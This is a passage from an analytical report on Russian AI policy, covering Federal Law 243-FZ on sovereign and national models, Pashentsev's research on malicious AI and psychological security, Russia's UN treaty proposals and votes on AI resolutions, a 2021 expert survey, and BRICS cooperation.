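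The lower house of parliament passed the revised bill on 8 July, and Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law 243-FZ. The law covers only large models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It creates two privileged categories. "Sovereign" models may contain only Russian components, while "national" ones may also use foreign open-source parts, as the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta explained. Both must keep their data in Russia and comply with traditional values. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the government will decide how to check this.

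The proposal to ban foreign AI failed, but the government may still decide where only sovereign or national models are allowed. In *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, the law firm Lidings expects this to mean mainly state information systems, but warns that the list could grow and force other users to give up foreign models. The rules on sovereign and national models are due to take effect on 1 March 2027, as the law firm Pepeliaev Group notes, and existing systems have until September 2032 to adapt.

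The law does less about deception than Pashentsev's ranking of threats would suggest. Developers and social networks must let people label audio and video made with large models, but the people who make it don't have to label it. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reported that labelling was compulsory, but Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) and the law firms Denuo and Lidings describe it as optional. A label would not have stopped the makers of the fake Putin address of 2023, who wanted to deceive. Still, the state made conformity with its values a condition of privileged status, while keeping labelling voluntary.

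The criticism about domestic opinion has most force here. People use large models to search, translate and summarise, so a test of a model's values can affect what they learn about their own government. Kamusella sees the law as a step from controlling networks and content "toward sovereign model behavior". He also argues that Russia's broad idea of information security creates a risk that officials will treat dissent and independent reporting as threats. This risk has a precedent in Russian law, which since March 2022 has made it a crime to spread what the state considers knowingly false information about the armed forces.

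Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security* (2026) connects the March proposal to articles in *Military Thought*, the Russian defence ministry's main journal, which have treated the formation of values as a security battlefield since at least 2014. It traces the idea to the Kremlin's response to the Moscow protests of 2011 and 2012. If so, the policy had a domestic purpose from the start, as well as that of countering any foreign threat officials believed they faced.

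The argument about dependence gained support in November, when the American company Anthropic barred employees of companies registered in Russia from using Claude, even when they were abroad. The Russian government had dropped a restriction of the same kind. Хартия'97's *Почти 90% россиян остались без искусственного интеллекта* (2026) relays an estimate that up to 90% of Claude's Russian users may have run into restrictions. The figure comes from MWS AI, a Russian company that sells AI itself, and rests partly on social media posts and a survey of subscribers. Claude was never officially available in Russia, and people reached it through foreign phone numbers and intermediaries. Even so, Anthropic's decision could cut off a business that had built its work around the model.

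Favouring Russian models does not by itself remove that dependence. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) argues that almost all of Russia's major AI systems are based on foreign models. An industry source told the Russian business outlet RBC that Sberbank's model would qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national. A national model built on Chinese open weights (the downloadable numbers that make a model run) would keep working if its supplier withdrew, but its owners would still need foreign developers for the next major improvement.

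### Did his work and state policy influence each other?

Pashentsev's work on AI cannot have shaped the 2016 doctrine, because he did not study the malicious use of AI systematically until November 2018. A drafter may have read his earlier work on psychological warfare, but this is only a guess.

The AI strategy came eleven months after his round table at the Foreign Ministry. That was enough time for the round table to influence it, but the timing is weak evidence that it did. Sberbank's leading role in drafting the strategy better explains its focus on growth and hardware. Drafters could also have written the ban on intentional harm without any theory of psychological security.

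The phrase "covert manipulation", which the ministry used in March 2026, is closer to Pashentsev's language, since he has long warned of hidden campaigns to manage perceptions. But the ministry could have drawn on other models, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which already prohibited certain AI systems that use deliberately manipulative techniques.

Pashentsev's 2024 report cites the AI strategy, as is normal for someone writing about a country's response to AI. Official policy documents are not known to cite him, but this proves little about his influence, because Russian presidential decrees refer to laws and other decrees rather than to academic work. Much better evidence would be minutes of a drafting group, an official's account of consulting him, or a ministry paper that used his three levels.

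His post at the Diplomatic Academy gives him access to diplomats, and his state research grants show that funding bodies thought the subject worth paying for. Both may also make it risky for him to criticise Russian policy. Neither shows whether officials acted on his conclusions. Kamusella cautions that a Russian cyber operation's consistency with the doctrine does not prove that the doctrine caused it. The same caution applies to a scholar whose views match the doctrine.

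A shared background explains much of the agreement, even if neither Pashentsev nor the official documents influenced the other. Pashentsev's 2024 report cites Russian work on psychological security that predates the first doctrine of 2000, by Roshchin and Sosnin in 1995 and by Grachev in 1998. Igor Panarin, who also taught at the Diplomatic Academy, argued in several books that the West waged information war against Russia and had helped to destroy the Soviet Union by the same means. His argument did not depend on AI. Many officials had reached similar conclusions after the first Chechen war of 1994 to 1996, believing that Russia had lost the "information war" despite its much stronger army.

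Pashentsev's vocabulary for AI comes from a Western source. In February 2018, nine months before his round table, Miles Brundage and colleagues from British and American institutions published a widely read report on the malicious use of artificial intelligence. Pashentsev cites it among the first attempts to classify such misuse, but objects that this kind of research rarely deals with psychological security. His contribution was to combine this Western work with a Russian concern about the public mind that was already decades old.

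## Russia's proposals at the United Nations and his calls for international control

Russian diplomats raised this concern at the United Nations twenty years before Pashentsev applied it to AI. They call it international information security. As in Russian domestic policy, they want the rules to cover content as well as computer networks, while Western governments want them to cover only the networks.

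### From a resolution to a draft treaty

Russia began by introducing a modest resolution, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1998), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote. In it the Assembly expressed concern that information technology could harm the security of states, and asked governments for their views on definitions and on whether to develop international principles. The resolution did not mention propaganda or values. Russia kept reintroducing it, and in 2010 the United States reversed its policy and co-sponsored it for the first time (Maurer 2011).

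Russia asked for much more in its 2011 draft *Convention on International Information Security*, which defined information warfare to include "mass psychological campaigns against the population of a State" that aim to destabilise society. The draft also listed as threats manipulating information to damage a society's "psychological or spiritual state" or its traditional values, and sending information across a border in breach of the receiving country's laws. States would have recognised aggressive information warfare as a crime against international peace and promised not to seek dominance over each other's information space. They would also have guaranteed free speech, but could have restricted it to protect "national and social security".

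In April 2021, President Putin approved new principles of state policy on international information security, replacing a 2013 version. A UN convention was still a formal aim. The threats listed include interference in other states' internal affairs and the use of technological dominance to monopolise markets. Russia would also promote an international mechanism to control the use of information technology for extremism or interference. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik thought this might mean an agency that monitored disinformation as well as cyberattacks. He expected the link between computer security and media content to be the main obstacle for Western countries.

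Russia submitted its *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations* in 2023, with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria as co-sponsors. Its drafters dropped most of the psychological language and cited earlier UN documents or proposals by states for seven of the eleven threats they listed. They cited none for the threat concerning content, defined as information that harms the "spiritual, moral and cultural environment of States" and endangers citizens. Each state would have the right to manage its own "information and cultural space". A UN body would verify compliance, but the sponsors left its design to later negotiations.

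None of these four documents mentions AI, but they could still cover it because they define threats by purpose and effect rather than by technology. Suppose a German broadcaster publishes an accurate report in Russian about the Russian army's losses. The Russian government could call the report interference that damages the country's political foundations, whether a journalist or a language model wrote it. The concept does not depend on whether the information is true.

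### The dispute over law and content

Western governments say that existing international law, including the UN Charter and the laws of war, already applies online. They would rather states follow it, along with eleven voluntary norms agreed at the UN in 2015, than spend years negotiating a treaty. They also fear that rules on content would give censorship the backing of international law. Russian practice supports that fear. In March 2022 a Moscow court declared Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, an extremist organisation. If a treaty required states to act together against "extremist" uses of technology, Russia could ask others to help enforce such rulings.

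According to an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the 2023 concept could also make states less accountable for what they do online. The concept forbids "unsubstantiated" accusations and says nobody should blame a state solely because an attack came from its territory. The second rule is sensible, since attackers often work through other people's computers. But the sponsors did not say who would judge the evidence, so an accused government could dismiss almost any charge as unsubstantiated.

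In March 2024, Russia told a UN working group that existing norms could not fully regulate the information space and that only a binding treaty could prevent conflict there (Russian Federation, 2024). In the Russian view, voluntary norms favour technologically strong states, which can ignore them with few consequences and can cut off weaker countries' access to technology. Small states have good reason to want binding rules, because they have few other ways to restrain powerful states.

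Russia is not one of those small states, however. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States blamed it for an attack on Viasat's satellite network in February 2022, which began about an hour before the invasion of Ukraine and disabled modems across Europe. Russia had already accepted the 2015 norms, one of which opposes attacks on critical infrastructure. A treaty would have made the obligation firmer, but without working verification it probably would not have stopped the attack.

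### What each side obtained

The two sides debated this in two successive working groups open to all UN members. Russia proposed the first in 2018 as a rival to a smaller group of government experts, and it finished in March 2021. The second ended in July 2025 with a report that every state accepted. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, includes a directory of national contacts for emergencies and a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, among the second group's results.

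Western governments kept the voluntary norms and avoided a commitment to negotiate a treaty. According to DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, Germany and other EU countries had been determined to prevent the new body from being used to negotiate one. Western governments got less than they wanted on existing law. According to Digital Watch, many delegations complained at the final session that the draft had dropped references to the laws of war but kept minority proposals for new conventions.

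Russia gained a single permanent forum where it can keep proposing a treaty and where decisions require consensus. In March 2024 it had called it "absolutely unacceptable" for other states to decide the forum's future by a simple majority in the General Assembly. The consensus rule also lets Western governments block the treaty Russia wants.

The Global Mechanism held its first full meeting on substance in July 2026. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* lists ransomware, attacks on infrastructure, AI and disinformation among the main concerns. Delegates described AI as a tool that finds software flaws automatically and produces convincing phishing messages and deepfakes in bulk. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) instead put threats to sovereignty and interference in internal affairs first in its report on the meeting.

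Russia did obtain a binding treaty on a narrower subject, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which it had initiated and the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* explains that Russia had also wanted the treaty to cover subversion and "discrediting the authorities", but that the adopted version deals with crimes such as hacking and fraud. A Russian official counted 95 signatories in October 2026, according to the state-owned Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026). Russia plans to ratify the convention with reservations.

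The argument over content may now move to an additional protocol. The legal news agency RAPSI (2026) reported that Vasily Nebenzya, Russia's ambassador to the UN, called for one in August 2026 to prevent terrorists from using new technologies. States will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiations. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) sees the meeting as another opportunity for Russia to pursue control over information.

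### How Russia has voted on AI

Russia has opposed UN resolutions on military AI while supporting a UN role in civilian AI.

| Date | Subject | Result in the General Assembly | Russia's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 to 4 | Against |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 to 3 | Against |
| December 2024 | AI in the military domain | 159 to 2 | Against, with North Korea |
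| August 2025 | Creation of a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | Without a vote | Did not block |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 to 2 | For |

Russian diplomats argue that existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human input, and that talks should stay in a specialised forum in Geneva that works by consensus. Western governments make a similar argument about cyberspace. Russia wants a new treaty on cyberspace, where it sees itself as the target of stronger opponents, but resists one on weapons that it is developing itself. Several Western governments are also inconsistent, since they want binding limits on autonomous weapons but see no need for a cyber treaty. The United States voted with Russia against the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025.

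Russia's support for the scientific panel fits its preference for bodies that give every state an equal say. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members. But Russia's support for the UN has limits. In September 2024, Russia tried to add a clause on non-interference to the Pact for the Future, a broad UN agreement whose digital annex called for the panel and the dialogue. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the change.

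In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, adopted a Russian resolution on AI by a margin of 20 votes. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December. CNews (2026), a Russian technology outlet, reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-wrote the resolution's 13 points, and that Western countries objected especially to those on the open exchange of technology. Such an exchange would help poorer countries and also Russia, which sanctions have cut off from the best AI chips. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so the text could not lift those sanctions. The narrow margin shows how far Russia is from the agreement it had in 1998.

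### Who would control the platforms

Pashentsev shares the central idea of Russian diplomacy, that psychological influence is a security problem that states should settle with each other. Russia's draft convention covered psychological campaigns seven years before his 2018 round table. The 2021 principles call for Russian scholars to help promote the country's initiatives abroad. His conferences and surveys would suit that purpose, but no public evidence shows that officials asked him to do this.

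Pashentsev wants more effective international control over digital platforms, but he considers modern states only partly fit to exercise it. In *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that separate legal and technical measures in a sick society at best gain time and at worst cover up its decline. He puts more faith in education and in a "socially oriented transformation of society". The official Russian texts contain no such doubts about governments and leave control to sovereign states and their laws.

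His doubt is reasonable, but he names no body that could supervise Google or Meta if governments are themselves open to capture by malicious interests. He also treats government fines as evidence that the largest technology companies disregard the public interest, listing European antitrust fines alongside Russian fines on Google, Facebook, Twitter, TikTok and Telegram for failing to delete content that the authorities considered illegal. Antitrust fines may support that conclusion, but a company fined for leaving a critic's post online may have served the public better than the government did. An international regulator would need a way to tell these cases apart.

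### The 2021 survey

Pashentsev's best evidence on international cooperation is a survey he ran between June and October 2021. He sent 13 questions to 58 specialists in 14 countries, and 19 experts from ten countries replied. Fifteen of them let him publish their answers. In one question, he asked how important international cooperation was in countering the malicious use of AI, which forums worked best and what hindered it.

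The experts disagreed about international cooperation. Vitali Romanovski, from Belarus, looked to the UN, including its working group on information security. Pavel Karasev, from Russia, thought that disagreements between states made broad cooperation unfeasible and preferred regional bodies such as BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO). Robert Borkowski, from Poland, proposed an international congress and a global report, perhaps under the UN. Matthew Crosston, from the United States, called international cooperation "almost irrelevant" because he thought malicious AI operated far below the level that laws and sanctions could reach.

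They agreed more about the obstacles. Romanovski mentioned distrust between the great powers, and the Russian lawyer Svetlana Gorokhova pointed to the race to lead in AI. An anonymous Belgian expert said geopolitical tensions blocked joint initiatives. Anna Bychkova, also from Russia, blamed lobbying by technology corporations, which she called "quasi-states". Borkowski said some states use AI maliciously and so have no interest in stricter rules.

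Pashentsev summed up the majority view as "International cooperation is very important, but…". That summary is fair, but it omits an important disagreement about the purpose of cooperation. Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay, who answered jointly from Britain, wanted an international framework partly because governments acting alone might violate freedom of expression. They cited arrests, internet shutdowns and laws against fake news that suppress dissent. Their concern is close to the Western objection to Russia's draft treaty, but Pashentsev does not discuss it in his review of the answers to this question.

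In his own comment, Pashentsev goes further than the answers. If cooperation fails and attacks grow, he expects countries to consider leaving the global internet. He writes that this would largely protect their people from foreign psychological attacks, but that the losses for each nation "would be enormous". He was more cautious about this than his government, which was already promoting what *Online Warfare* (2021), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, describes as a "sovereign internet". Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in March 2022.

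The survey shows which arguments specialists were making, but it cannot measure expert opinion. Seven of the 19 respondents were Russian, and none came from Brazil, China, India or South Africa, then the other BRICS members. Pashentsev had already worked with seven of the respondents. He also chose people who studied AI's social and political effects, so it is unsurprising that none dismissed the threat. Ten said that malicious AI would "strongly" increase the danger to international psychological security by 2030 and nine said "noticeably", so one changed answer would have reversed the majority.

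Pashentsev admits that the survey's geographical range was limited and does not claim it was comprehensive. Even so, his conclusion warns of "techno-fascism" and a possible Third World War, neither of which the survey asked about. The finding about obstacles to cooperation is better supported, because respondents from countries on opposing sides named similar ones.

Pashentsev found one hopeful sign in November 2021, when a UN committee adopted a joint Russian and American resolution on behaviour in cyberspace without a vote, which he called a good example of what was possible. Russia invaded Ukraine less than four months later, and by 2023 its partners for the convention were Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria.

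### BRICS as an alternative

In the 2024 report by the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting, Pashentsev divides associations of states into aggressive military blocs, which he says have led the world into destructive wars, and groups that seek an alternative to the present order. He puts BRICS in the second category. Its members, he writes, have more than 45% of the world's population and 32% of its output, measured by purchasing power, while the G7 group of rich democracies has 30% of output. He believes these resources would let BRICS solve global problems in everyone's interest.

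BRICS has no joint army or mutual defence treaty, so it differs from NATO. But Russia also leads a military alliance, the CSTO, and its 2021 principles name both BRICS and the CSTO as partners on information security. Belonging to a peaceful association also does not make a member peaceful, since Russia had been in BRICS for over a decade when it invaded Ukraine.

BRICS agreements on AI are modest. In 2023 China's president, Xi Jinping, announced that the members would set up an AI study group, and Putin promised detailed discussion of AI under Russia's chairmanship in 2024. At Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement that gave the UN the central role in governing AI and stressed national sovereignty and access for developing countries. These are Russian themes too, but the statement is not binding. Pashentsev's report offers little evidence that BRICS can protect its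 members from malicious AI, because it leaves out their responses to the threat, which it describes as still taking shape.

The BRICS members also disagree on questions that an agreement would have to settle. In the December 2023 vote on autonomous weapons, Russia and India voted against, China abstained, and Brazil and South Africa voted in favour. A year later, Russia was the only BRICS member to vote against the resolution on military AI. India and China also dispute their border, and Egypt and Ethiopia have quarrelled for years over a dam on the Nile.

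BRICS members also have different interests in American technology. Sanctions have pushed Russia to do without it, while the United Arab Emirates, which joined in 2024, agreed in 2025 to host a very large AI data centre with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. A common BRICS policy against dependence on Big Tech would mean the Emirates giving up an investment that Russia could not replace.
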